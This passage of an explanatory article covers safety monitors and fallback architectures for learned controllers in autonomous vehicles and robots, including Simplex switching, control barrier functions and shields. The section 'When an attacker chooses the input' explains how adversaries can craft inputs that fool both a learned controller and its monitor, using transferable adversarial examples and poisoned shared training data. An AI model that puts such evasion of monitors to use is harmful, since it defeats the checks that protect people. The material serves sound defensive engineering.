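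Part of the excess for camera and lidar comes from distance, because distant objects are hard for both to detect, but some of it remains at close range. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 19 percent of all objects and 33 percent of those that the lidar detector had missed. Adding the camera still cut the share of objects missed at this range from 15.6 to 5.2 percent. That is a reduction of two thirds, but it would have been more than four fifths if the two detectors' misses were independent.

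These figures do not measure how often a real car fails. Cao and colleagues scored each object in each frame separately and counted a badly placed detection as a miss, while a car gets many frames to find an obstacle. The proportions also depend on the two detectors they chose. Their object labels do not record light or weather, which can affect both sensors at once. Nagao and Machida used one simulated town, and their error rates include false detections as well as misses.

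The source of the diversity also matters. When Nagao and Machida gave one network views from five cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart, the errors common to all views fell from 19.4 to 9.7 percent. Five different networks given a single image had only 4.4 percent of errors in common.

Even then, voting among diverse networks may not improve detection. Nagao and Machida tried majority voting with all 35 possible groups of three networks. The best group scored 0.571 on a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, below the 0.588 of the best single network, RetinaNet. A majority vote discards any object that only one network has found, and this loss can outweigh the errors that the vote corrects. In obstacle detection, the discarded object may be one that the system needs to avoid.

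Researchers are finding similar patterns in programs written by language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which majority voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models gave less than half the gain expected if their failures were independent, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompt. The paper also cites evidence that errors become more strongly correlated as models become more capable. These findings are a reason to measure the correlation again whenever a better perception network replaces an old one in a car, although the numbers themselves do not apply to perception networks.

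The choice of measure can hide how often two components fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses "redundancy effectiveness", the gain from voting divided by the gain predicted if failures were independent. In the worked example above, a second version should have cut the failure probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ but cut it only to 10⁻⁴. That is 90 percent of the predicted gain, even though the pair fails a hundred times as often as predicted. For a safety claim, the joint failure rate is the number to report.

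### When an attacker chooses the input

All these probabilities describe inputs that arise in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for an input on which both components fail. For example, a pattern that causes the sign reader to misread a road sign without triggering the monitor might appear by chance on only one sign in a billion. An attacker who finds that pattern can paint it on as many signs as they like, and on those signs the probability of joint failure is close to 1.

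In the simulated attacks described earlier, painted lines on the road steered a learned controller off course, and the monitor raised an alarm every time. But those lines targeted only the controller. An attacker who knows about the monitor can search for an attack that misleads the controller without triggering the monitor's alarm, and when both components are neural networks, the same kind of search works on both. A monitor's detection rate against attacks on the controller alone is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect attacks designed to evade it.

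The attacker may not even need access to the monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists two weaknesses that learned checkers share. An input designed to fool one model often fools others, and corrupted examples in a shared pool of training data can affect every model trained on it. A check that uses another sensor and ordinary code makes the attack harder, because one physical object then has to fool two quite different systems. The two systems' failures are still not independent, since the attacker can look for an object that fools both.

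### A safer controller in a less safe car

Retraining only one of two components can change how often they fail together. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, using a simulated car in CARLA. A neural network drove the car directly from sensor data. The monitor used ordinary code rather than a learned model to find obstacles in lidar measurements. It estimated their relative speed from two successive scans and braked hard if the car came too close.

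Terrosi and colleagues saved the driving network at five points during its training, called checkpoints, to get controllers C1 to C5. They tested each controller in the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 trips through a town, each at four levels of traffic with four random variations per level. The default traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

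Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same drive with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that the original hazard never arose. The replay shows whether the monitor could have prevented that crash.

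Coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented. The crash rate of the whole car is then

P(crash) = P(controller crash) × (1 − coverage)

where both rates are per kilometre. In default traffic the results were:

| Controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
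| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

C5 was the safest driver, with 42 percent fewer crashes than C2. But coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57 although nobody had changed the monitor, and the whole car became slightly less safe:

- With C2, P(crash) = 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.120.
- With C5, P(crash) = 0.29 × 0.43 ≈ 0.125.

Over 100 kilometres, C2 would cause 50 crashes, of which the monitor would prevent 38 and miss 12. C5 would cause 29, of which the monitor would prevent 16 to 17 and miss 12 to 13. The extra training had removed only the kind of crash that the monitor could already prevent. Coverage therefore depends on the controller as well as the monitor, because it is an average over the hazards that the controller gets into, and retraining changes the mix of those hazards.

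In default traffic the difference between the two cars is so small that rounding in the published figures could account for it. The other traffic levels give stronger evidence:

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
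| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.192 | 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26 percent less often than C2 alone, but with the monitor added, the car with C5 crashed 18 percent more often than the car with C2. A developer who tested only the controllers would therefore choose C5, even though the whole car crashed less often with C2.

A developer might also measure the monitor's coverage once, with C2, and reuse the figure after the update. Averaged over the four traffic levels, this would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the car with C5, which is 39 percent below the measured rate of 0.174. A stored library of hazards has the same weakness if it comes from the old controller, because the new controller leads the car into different hazards.

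Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not whether it is common or rare in real vehicles. Their car drove very poorly, and even with C5 it crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. They chose such an immature system because it produces enough crashes to count. Training could also help, since the complete car was much safer with C5 than with C1. The monitor reduced crashes for every controller.

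The set-up also favoured the monitor, because the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. On a real road, sudden needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. With C5 in default traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.6 percent of simulation steps, or one step every 17 seconds on average at ten steps a second.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. This is much more work than testing each separately, and it becomes harder as the controller improves because hazards become rarer. If a controller gets into one hazard every 100,000 kilometres, it would have to drive 30 million kilometres to produce the about 300 hazards needed to support a coverage of 99 percent, and another 30 million after the next update.

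### Retraining the monitor

If a new controller makes an old monitor less effective, an obvious response is to retrain the monitor too. Stocco and Tonella tried this in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, with a simulated car whose monitor was an autoencoder.

They advise training such a novelty detector on the same data as the driving network. The case for diversity still applies to a second obstacle detector, which should be trained on trailers that were missing from the first one's data. A novelty detector has a different job, which is to raise an alarm when an input, such as a trailer, is unlike the driving network's training data. However, two networks trained on the same data can still generalise differently, which leads to false alarms and missed detections.

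Stocco and Tonella therefore collect images for which the monitor raised an alarm although the car seemed to be driving well, and retrain the monitor to accept them. They judge the driving by the driving network's uncertainty about its own output and by how far the car strays from the middle of its lane. In a preliminary test, retraining greatly reduced false alarms without reducing the detection of real anomalies. They list retesting the updated monitor as an unsolved problem, because a network can lose old abilities when it learns new ones.

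The way the images are selected can create shared errors. A car may have low uncertainty and be centred in its lane while approaching an overturned trailer it has not recognised. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm and the car narrowly misses the trailer. Unless someone marks the episode as dangerous, the uncertainty and lane-position measures would both class the alarm as false, and retraining would make the monitor less likely to raise it next time.

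## Can a simple verified controller take over in time?

The monitors described so far look for signs that a learned component is wrong, and their usefulness changes when engineers retrain that component. The Simplex architecture avoids this dependence by pairing the learned controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and switching to the simple controller while it can still keep the plant safe. Engineers can then retrain the learned controller without redoing the safety argument, as long as the assumptions behind the simple controller hold.

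### A design for untrusted upgrades

The architecture began as a way to replace control software in running factories and defence systems. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) explain in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* that many operators kept outdated programs because a faulty update could halt production. Voting among three computers did not help. If engineers upgraded one computer, the other two outvoted it, and if they upgraded two, any faulty output from the new version outvoted the old one.

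In its usual form, the Simplex architecture has three parts:

- The high-performance controller normally runs the plant. It can be complex, and nobody has to verify it. In a learning-enabled system, this is the learned controller.
- The verified fallback takes over from it when necessary.
- The switching logic decides which controller's commands reach the actuators.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated an early version of this approach on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control program while it was running, and report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. The same safety argument applies to a neural network as to any other untested upgrade.

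*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. A fast program that nobody can verify rearranges a list, and a small verified program checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

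A steering or braking command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Sha's solution is to check only whether the fallback could still stabilise the plant after the command has taken effect. The states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe form the recoverable set, and the switching logic must hand over before the plant leaves it. This may be before anything looks wrong, since a car can be well clear of an obstacle and already be unable to stop in time.

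### The recoverable set of a braking car

In the example car, the simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. The earlier stopping distance of about 19 metres left out the t = 0.2 seconds that the brakes take to respond. With that delay, at v = 15 m/s and a = 6 m/s², the car needs

vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m

At this speed, the car is in the recoverable set if the obstacle is at least 21.75 metres away. The minimum distance is 10.3 metres at 10 m/s and 37.3 metres at 20 m/s.

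The switching logic runs ten times a second, and the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. It must therefore brake whenever the distance is below 21.75 + 1.5 = 23.25 metres, because by the next check it may be too late. Suppose the obstacle comes into view at 40 metres. The later checks then find it at 23.5, 22.0 and 20.5 metres:

| Distance at the check | Threshold of 23.25 m | Threshold of 21.75 m |
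| --- | --- | --- |
| 23.5 m | Learned controller continues | Learned controller continues |
| 22.0 m | Fallback brakes, and the car stops with 0.25 m to spare | Learned controller continues |
| 20.5 m | Car is already braking | Fallback brakes, and the car hits the obstacle at 3.9 m/s |

These figures assume the learned controller holds the speed steady between checks. If it can accelerate the car at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the threshold has to be 24.1 metres.

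### Two ways to compute the set

For a car braking in a straight line, engineers can calculate the recoverable set with school physics. For a pendulum or an aircraft, they often use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state x a number V(x) that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. V falls as long as the fallback is in control, so a plant that starts in the region where V(x) ≤ c, for some level c, stays in that region. Engineers look for the largest such region that contains no unsafe state.

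A cart on a short track shows how this works. Let e be its distance from the middle of the track in metres and w its velocity in metres per second. The fallback accelerates it at −e − w, pushing it back towards the middle and damping its motion. A suitable function is

V = 1.5e² + ew + w²

Under the fallback, V changes at the rate −(e² + w²), which is negative everywhere except at the target. The region V ≤ c is an ellipse. If the track's edges are one metre from its middle, the largest ellipse that fits has c = 1.25.

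A cart half a metre from the middle and moving outwards at 0.5 m/s has V = 0.875, so it is recoverable. A cart at 0.95 metres, moving outwards at 0.1 m/s, has V = 1.46 and lies outside the ellipse. The fallback would still stop it within about half a centimetre, well before the end of the track. The ellipse excludes this safe state because an ellipse cannot match the exact shape of the recoverable set.

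With more state variables, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, written xᵀPx ≤ c, where P is a matrix. For a linear plant that follows ẋ = Ax under the fallback, engineers choose a positive-definite matrix Q and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. Real plants are rarely linear, so engineers must then check how far from the target the result still holds. Yang, Islam and colleagues instead prove safety with similar functions called barrier certificates.

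Reachability analysis can give a less conservative answer because it starts from the plant's current state. At each check, the computer works out every state the plant could reach if the learned controller acts until the next check and the fallback then takes over. If all of these states are safe and every path ends in a region already known to be recoverable, the learned controller keeps control. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

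Suppose the example car measures distance to within 0.5 metres and speed to within 0.3 m/s, and that its brakes slow it at 5 m/s² or more. If it measures 30 metres and 15 m/s, the obstacle may be only 29.5 metres away and the car may be moving at 15.3 m/s. By the next check, the gap could be 27.97 metres. Stopping would take at most 15.3 × 0.2 + 15.3²/(2 × 5) = 26.47 metres, so the learned controller may continue. At a measured distance of 28 metres, the gap at the next check could be only 25.97 metres, so the fallback has to brake now.

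For a pendulum with limited motor force, combining a precomputed set with real-time reachability made the usable region 227 percent larger than an earlier method did. The calculation has to finish in time, however, which is difficult. If engineers can't guarantee that it will, the switching logic should switch to the simple controller by default. The computer also has to enclose curved sets of states in simpler shapes, and the excess grows with each step, so the prediction may eventually include unsafe states that the plant could never reach.

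A neural network can estimate the set quickly, but this puts a learned component back into the trusted part. Ferreira and Krogh used such a network in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions* (1998), for a Simplex system that controlled the depth of a submerged vessel. If the network overestimates the set, the fallback takes over too late, so the network needs the kind of evidence the architecture was meant to avoid needing.

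### Why the learned controller needs no proof

Suppose the plant starts in the recoverable set. At each check, the switching logic computes every state the plant could be in at the next one. If all those states are recoverable, the learned controller continues and the plant is still in the set at the next check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over while the plant is still in the set and can keep it safe from there. The same reasoning applies at every later check, however the learned controller chooses its commands, even if it chooses them at random.

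In Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car, retraining the driving network lowered the monitor's coverage. In a Simplex system whose assumptions all hold, coverage is 100 percent for every controller. But if an assumption fails, the choice of controller matters, because an aggressive one brings the plant to the edge of the recoverable set more often.

The example car shows how much depends on each assumption. Its switching logic expects to need 21.75 metres to stop from a measured speed of 15 m/s:

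| Assumption | What is actually true | Distance needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant model | The road is wet, and braking reaches only 4 m/s² | 31.1 m |
| State estimate | The true speed is 15.75 m/s | 23.8 m |
| Timing | The brakes respond after 0.4 s | 24.75 m |
| Actuators | Half the braking force is lost | 40.5 m |

On the wet road, a car that starts its fallback at 22 metres hits the obstacle at 8.5 m/s, or about 31 km/h. With half its braking force, it cannot stop even if it reacts the moment the obstacle comes into view. The state estimate also includes the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the detector that missed the trailer, the fallback never starts.

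Engineers can calculate the set for the worst conditions they consider possible. *Robust Region-of-Attraction Estimation* (Topcu, Packard and colleagues, 2010) does this for plants whose parameters lie within known bounds, and applies it to a model of an aircraft's pitching motion. Damage can take a plant outside those bounds. For example, a fallback designed for a healthy aircraft may not be able to fly one with a jammed elevator, as happened on Delta Flight 1080. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) points out that a physical failure can change how the plant moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works, and proposes a version for software and physical failures that occur together.

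The software around the fallback must also work. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching logic, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the design allows for.

### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two machines that address these conditions. On each, a hypervisor divides one computer into two isolated parts. The neural network runs in the untrusted part, while the fallback controller and the switching logic run in the trusted part. Only the trusted part can command the motors.

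The Furuta pendulum is a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network keeps it upright, with a classical controller as the fallback. The state x consists of two angles and their rates of change, and the recoverable set is the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1. Every two milliseconds, the switching logic calculates xᵀPx and checks that the network's commands are still arriving. When a push drove the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control, the fallback took over and brought it back.

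The check took less than half a microsecond. The full loop through the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds, just within the four-millisecond control period. If a command arrives late, the system can treat it like any other fault and switch to the simple controller.

The pendulum's guarantee has a gap because the switching logic checks only the current state, so one bad command could in principle push the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that it never happened in extensive experiments and that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. They also tested points on the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the plant's parameters by 5 percent, and the fallback recovered from every point they tested. They note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

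The rover drives along a corridor using a camera and lidar. Its fallback limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and 1 m/s in a middle zone, and stops the rover in the innermost zone. The trusted part uses only the lidar, which measures distance directly and needs no learned component to interpret its data. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the trusted part triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

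Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. They tested the front zones at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s. They kept the side zones smaller to avoid needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, and justified this partly by noting that the network's output cannot exceed 1 m/s. The side protection therefore relies on a property of the untrusted network. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's output, the rover still finished the course without a collision, but this demonstration does not establish a failure rate.

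### Following a path

Jäger and colleagues have published two Simplex designs for delivery robots that must stay within one metre of a planned path. The earlier design, in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), combines a learned controller with a fallback that steers towards a point one metre ahead on the path at no more than 0.5 m/s. To find the recoverable set, the researchers simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. In the region they selected, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They subtracted 0.05 metres, the furthest the robot can move in one control period, to get the switching limit.

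They then ran each controller 30 times on each of two simulated tracks. They also tested a version of the learned controller whose training they had stopped early to make it unsafe:

| Track and learned controller | Largest deviation alone | With Simplex | Average speed alone | With Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curved, fully trained | 0.23 m | 0.19 m | 0.54 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Curved, training stopped early | 2.88 m | 0.59 m | 0.78 m/s | 0.59 m/s |
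| Square, fully trained | 1.38 m | 0.71 m | 0.73 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| Square, training stopped early | 2.75 m | 0.94 m | 0.81 m/s | 0.50 m/s |

The robot stayed within a metre of the path in every Simplex run, but on the square track it strayed further than the analysis's worst case of 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the track's sharp corners, which resemble ordinary street corners but did not appear in the random paths used for more than a million simulations. The robot stayed within its limit only because the one-metre margin was larger than the calculated worst case.

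The later design replaces sampling with proofs over whole sets of states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, divide path curvatures into narrow ranges and compute a recoverable set for each in advance, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and intersects the sets that apply. This provides much of the benefit of real-time reachability with little computation during driving. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

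The robot also has two fallbacks, a slower one with a larger recoverable set and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. The learned controller may continue as long as either fallback could recover the robot. In simulation, this modestly raised the average deviation at which a fallback took over, from 0.41 metres with the slower fallback alone to 0.44 metres with both.

When the simulation used the same equations as the proof, predicting one control period ahead was enough, and the robot stayed within a metre in all the runs. The physical robot did not behave like the equations. Jäger and colleagues deliberately injected faults while it drove in circles and counted how often it went beyond a metre. Adding up their results for all fallbacks and curvatures gives:

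| Prediction horizon | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for the modeled plant, but the real robot has effects that the equations leave out, such as wheel slip and slow actuators. Looking further ahead compensates by triggering the switch earlier, but the required horizon has to be found by experiment because the proof does not provide it. By the rule of three, 70 interventions without a violation support a violation rate of at most about 4 percent per intervention. All three violations at the half-second horizon occurred with the two fallbacks combined, so the more elaborate design was less robust at that horizon.

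Finally, Jäger and colleagues (2026) let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track. They used a horizon of 0.6 seconds, between the value that had failed and the one that had worked. In three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from the path.

### Recovery by a deadline

A fallback that eventually brings the plant back may be too slow to be useful. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design fallbacks that must return the plant to its normal operating region by a deadline without leaving the safe region on the way. They turn the deadline into a minimum rate at which V must fall. If V loses a share α of its value at each step and the plant has N steps to recover, they require

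α ≥ 1 − (r/R)^(2/N)

Here r is the distance from the target to the nearest point on the boundary of the normal region, and R is the distance from the target to the furthest point on the boundary of the safe region. With r/R = 0.5, a deadline of 2.5 seconds and ten steps a second, N is 25 and V must fall by at least 5.4 percent per step. An optimisation program then searches for the controller with the largest recoverable ellipsoid that achieves this rate.

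The formula is exact only when the ellipsoid is a sphere. If the ellipsoid is elongated, V can fall at the predicted rate while the plant's distance from the target falls more slowly, and the derivation does not account for this difference. If the longest axis is twice the shortest, the guaranteed recovery time in this example doubles to 50 steps. In the published simulations of an aircraft's pitch and an inverted pendulum, the plants did recover by their deadlines.

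A tighter deadline also shrinks the recoverable set. For the pendulum, Adhikary and Dey found usable fallbacks for deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds, but the sets for a one-second deadline were too small to be useful. Their method applies only to linearised models, which are accurate only near the chosen operating point.

### Handing control back

After a recovery, the system should return control to the learned controller, because its error may have been specific to one input. But if the learned controller regains control as soon as the plant re-enters the recoverable set, it may push the plant straight out again. The two controllers could then alternate at every check. This chattering wears out actuators and can make a plant unstable even if each controller would stabilise it alone.

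The instability arises because each controller has its own Lyapunov function. A state that looks close to the target by one function may look far away by the other. Suppose that changing controllers can multiply the relevant value by up to μ, and that each step afterwards reduces it by a share α. Over N steps, the value falls overall only if

μ(1 − α)ᴺ < 1

For μ = 3 and α = 0.05, a controller must stay in control for at least 22 steps, a minimum called the dwell time. In Simplex, the dwell time applies to the fallback, because a learned controller may not stabilise the plant at all. The fallback must bring the plant well inside the recoverable set before giving up control.

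In the 2025 path-tracking design, the dwell time is 12.45 seconds, the longest the fallback took to settle in simulation. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about six metres in that time, more than half the length of the square track's longer sides. This is one reason for the low average speeds.

Another solution is to use different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. The pendulum's fallback takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. Because the expression is quadratic, the inner ellipsoid is about a third as wide as the outer one in every direction. Jäger and colleagues (2026) similarly keep the fallback in control until the robot enters an inner ellipsoid, rather than for a fixed time. Adhikary and Dey switch among several fallbacks and keep each one active for at least two steps, so the system cannot switch endlessly within a short time.

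A person can also make the decision. After the rover makes a safety stop, an operator must acknowledge it before the network can drive again. This prevents chattering, but it requires an operator and a place where the rover can safely wait.

### Is the fallback too cautious?

The most common objection is that the learned controller can use its abilities only where the fallback could still keep the system safe. Jäger and colleagues accept this as a limit of the architecture. The loss of performance can be large. At 30 m/s on a motorway, the example car needs 6 + 75 = 81 metres to stop, plus 3 metres for the interval between checks. If it assumes the car ahead could stop instantly, it must keep a gap of 84 metres. Drivers who leave a two-second gap are only 60 metres behind, so the fallback would brake constantly in normal traffic.

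Better models recover much of this loss. A car ahead that brakes at no more than 8 m/s² still travels at least 56 metres before it stops, so a gap of 28 metres is enough. However, the safety argument then depends on an assumption about the other car's braking, which is false if that car hits a wall. The larger recoverable sets and additional fallbacks described above avoid such assumptions, but they take more computation and design work. Some designs correct individual commands instead of replacing the whole controller, which can interfere less with the learned controller.

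A harder objection is that some plants have no safe stop. An aircraft must keep flying, whereas a car can usually brake to a standstill, though stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too. In 1995, Sha and colleagues included a safety controller for such plants, which do not fail safely by themselves. The pendulum is one example, since its fallback controller must keep balancing the pole for as long as it is in control.

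According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary one as a fallback. The secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within the states that the secondary one can stabilise.

This answers the objection as it applies to keeping an aircraft stable, but not to completing the flight. The 777 has pilots who can choose an airport and land. On a pilotless aircraft, a fallback that holds altitude and heading can keep flying only until the fuel or battery runs out. Before then, something must find a place to land, which takes perception and planning that are much harder to verify than a stabilising controller.

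### Recovering instead of abstaining

The same problem arises for monitors that make a learned component withhold its output when an input looks unfamiliar. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, call this approach "detect and abstain" and object that it raises needless alarms, because unfamiliar inputs often cause no failure. In hospitals, needless alarms have endangered patients because staff became tired of them. Lin and Lee also object that abstaining leaves the system without a decision, which is dangerous when no person is there to make one.

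They propose to "monitor and recover" instead. The monitor would predict violations of a safety requirement, as Lin and colleagues' conformal monitor does, rather than only flag unfamiliar inputs. Recovery would mean altering the incoming data so that the learned component can process them reliably.

For recovery, Lin and Lee describe SuperStAR, a system that corrects images before they reach a classifier, for example by removing noise or adjusting contrast. A second network, trained by trial and error, chooses a sequence of corrections that brings the new images statistically closer to a set of familiar ones. This restored part of the accuracy the classifier had lost on images affected by changes such as bad weather, without retraining the classifier.

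The argument against abstaining is strongest for a system with only one controller. In a Simplex system, the fallback acts whenever the learned controller is rejected. Lin and Lee add a way to keep the learned controller useful for longer, which would reduce the drawbacks of a cautious fallback. Their method cannot replace the fallback, because the network that chooses the image corrections is also a learned component and can choose badly. Some errors also have nothing to do with image quality. Adjusting the contrast of a sharp, well-lit photograph of an overturned trailer does not fill the gap in the detector's training data.

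## Can a fence keep a learned controller within safe limits?

A fence is a limit on actions or on the operating region, enforced from outside the learned component. The learned controller still decides everything within the limit, whereas in a Simplex system it loses all influence on the plant when the fallback takes over. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe a safety architecture that can include both fences, which they call shielding, and fallbacks, which they call switching.

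Fences come in three main kinds:

- A limit on place or conditions keeps the plant inside a region, such as a band of altitudes or one side of a line on the map (a geofence).
- A limit on commands cuts off any command outside a fixed range, whatever the plant is doing.
- A filter lets safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command.

Enforcing a position limit usually requires a filter, because an aircraft that starts turning only when it reaches the boundary will cross it.

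Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put fences on a modified F-16 fighter jet and had a pilot try to break through them. One fence cut off any command for a load factor (the g-force on the pilot) outside the range from 0.2 to 4 g. Others kept the aircraft behind a geofence and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. These used a variant of the filter that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

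command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the blending starts. With β = 1, the backup contributes 5 percent of the command at h = 3, half of it at h = 0.7 and all of it at h = 0. The pilot therefore loses control gradually and gets it back by turning away from the limit.

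The aircraft passed all 14 tests, flown in September 2024, but the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The real aircraft's load factor overshot the command, which cannot happen in the simplified model behind the fence, where the load factor only lags behind the command. Fourteen passes support a failure rate of at most about 19 percent per test. A person also gave the commands, so the flights show that the fence can resist deliberately unsafe commands, but not how a learned controller behaves behind it.

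### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative when it is not. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive constant. The plant may approach the edge of the safe region, but it must do so ever more slowly, and at the edge itself, where h = 0, h may not fall any further. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a plant that starts safe stays safe.

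Suppose a robot is at distance d from a wall and drives towards it at a commanded speed u. With h = d, the rate dh/dt is −u, and the condition becomes

u ≤ αd

With α = 0.5 per second and d = 4 m, the limit is 2 m/s. If the robot always drives at the limit, it will never touch the wall. After two seconds, it will be 1.5 metres from the wall and its limit will be 0.74 m/s.

When the robot can also move sideways, the filter solves a small optimisation at every step. It looks for the command u that minimises

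‖u − u_learned‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where u_learned is what the learned controller asked for. With a single limit and a robot that takes velocity commands, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the answer as a formula. If the command breaks the limit, the filter changes it to

u = u_learned + [(b − a·u_learned) / ‖a‖²] a

where a is the gradient of h, the direction in which safety increases fastest, and b = −αh. Suppose the learned controller asks for 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. At four metres, the formula gives 2 m/s towards the wall and still 1 m/s along it. A complete handover would have replaced both numbers.

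The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A car cannot, so its barrier function has to include its brakes. For the example car, with brakes that slow it at 6 m/s² and ignoring their delay, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2 × 6)

This is the distance that would remain after full braking, and it is positive only in the recoverable set. If c is the commanded acceleration, dh/dt = −v − vc/6, and the condition becomes

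c ≤ 6 × (αh/v − 1)

At 15 m/s with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, h is 21.25. With α = 0.5, the upper limit on acceleration is −1.75 m/s², so the car must already be braking gently. The required braking then rises to about 3.6 m/s² before easing off. The Simplex fallback did not intervene until the obstacle was 23.25 metres away, then braked at 6 m/s². As α grows, the fence acts later and more sharply, and its behaviour approaches that of the Simplex switch.

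All this depends on measuring the state accurately. If the robot is three metres from the wall but measures four, the fence allows 2 m/s where the true limit is 1.5 m/s. If the error stays at one metre, the robot hits the wall after 2.8 seconds, still moving at 0.5 m/s.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for errors up to a known bound ε. In the wall example their condition reduces to

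u ≤ α(measured d − ε)

With ε = 1 m, this gives the correct limit of 1.5 m/s. But if the measurement was already accurate, the robot slows more than it needs to and stops a metre short of the wall.

### Shields from temporal-logic rules

Some rules concern a sequence of events rather than a distance. After a safety stop, for example, a robot must not move until an operator has acknowledged the stop. Temporal logic is a formal language for these rules, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A shield is a component that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of such a rule.

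For example, a robot might move along a corridor divided into cells, under the rule "always not crash". At each step it moves forward zero, one or two cells, and this speed can change by at most one between steps. If only two cells are free ahead and the robot moves two, it will reach the wall and crash on the next step, because it can slow only to speed 1. The shield therefore allows speed 2 only if at least three cells are free.

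To find such rules automatically, a program marks every crash state as bad, then marks every state in which all available actions lead to a bad state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that leads to a marked state. This method requires a complete model of what each action can do, and the model grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten values each have ten billion combinations.

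*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers have studied the theory widely but applied it little, and gives the work of modelling as one reason. (Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error with rewards.)

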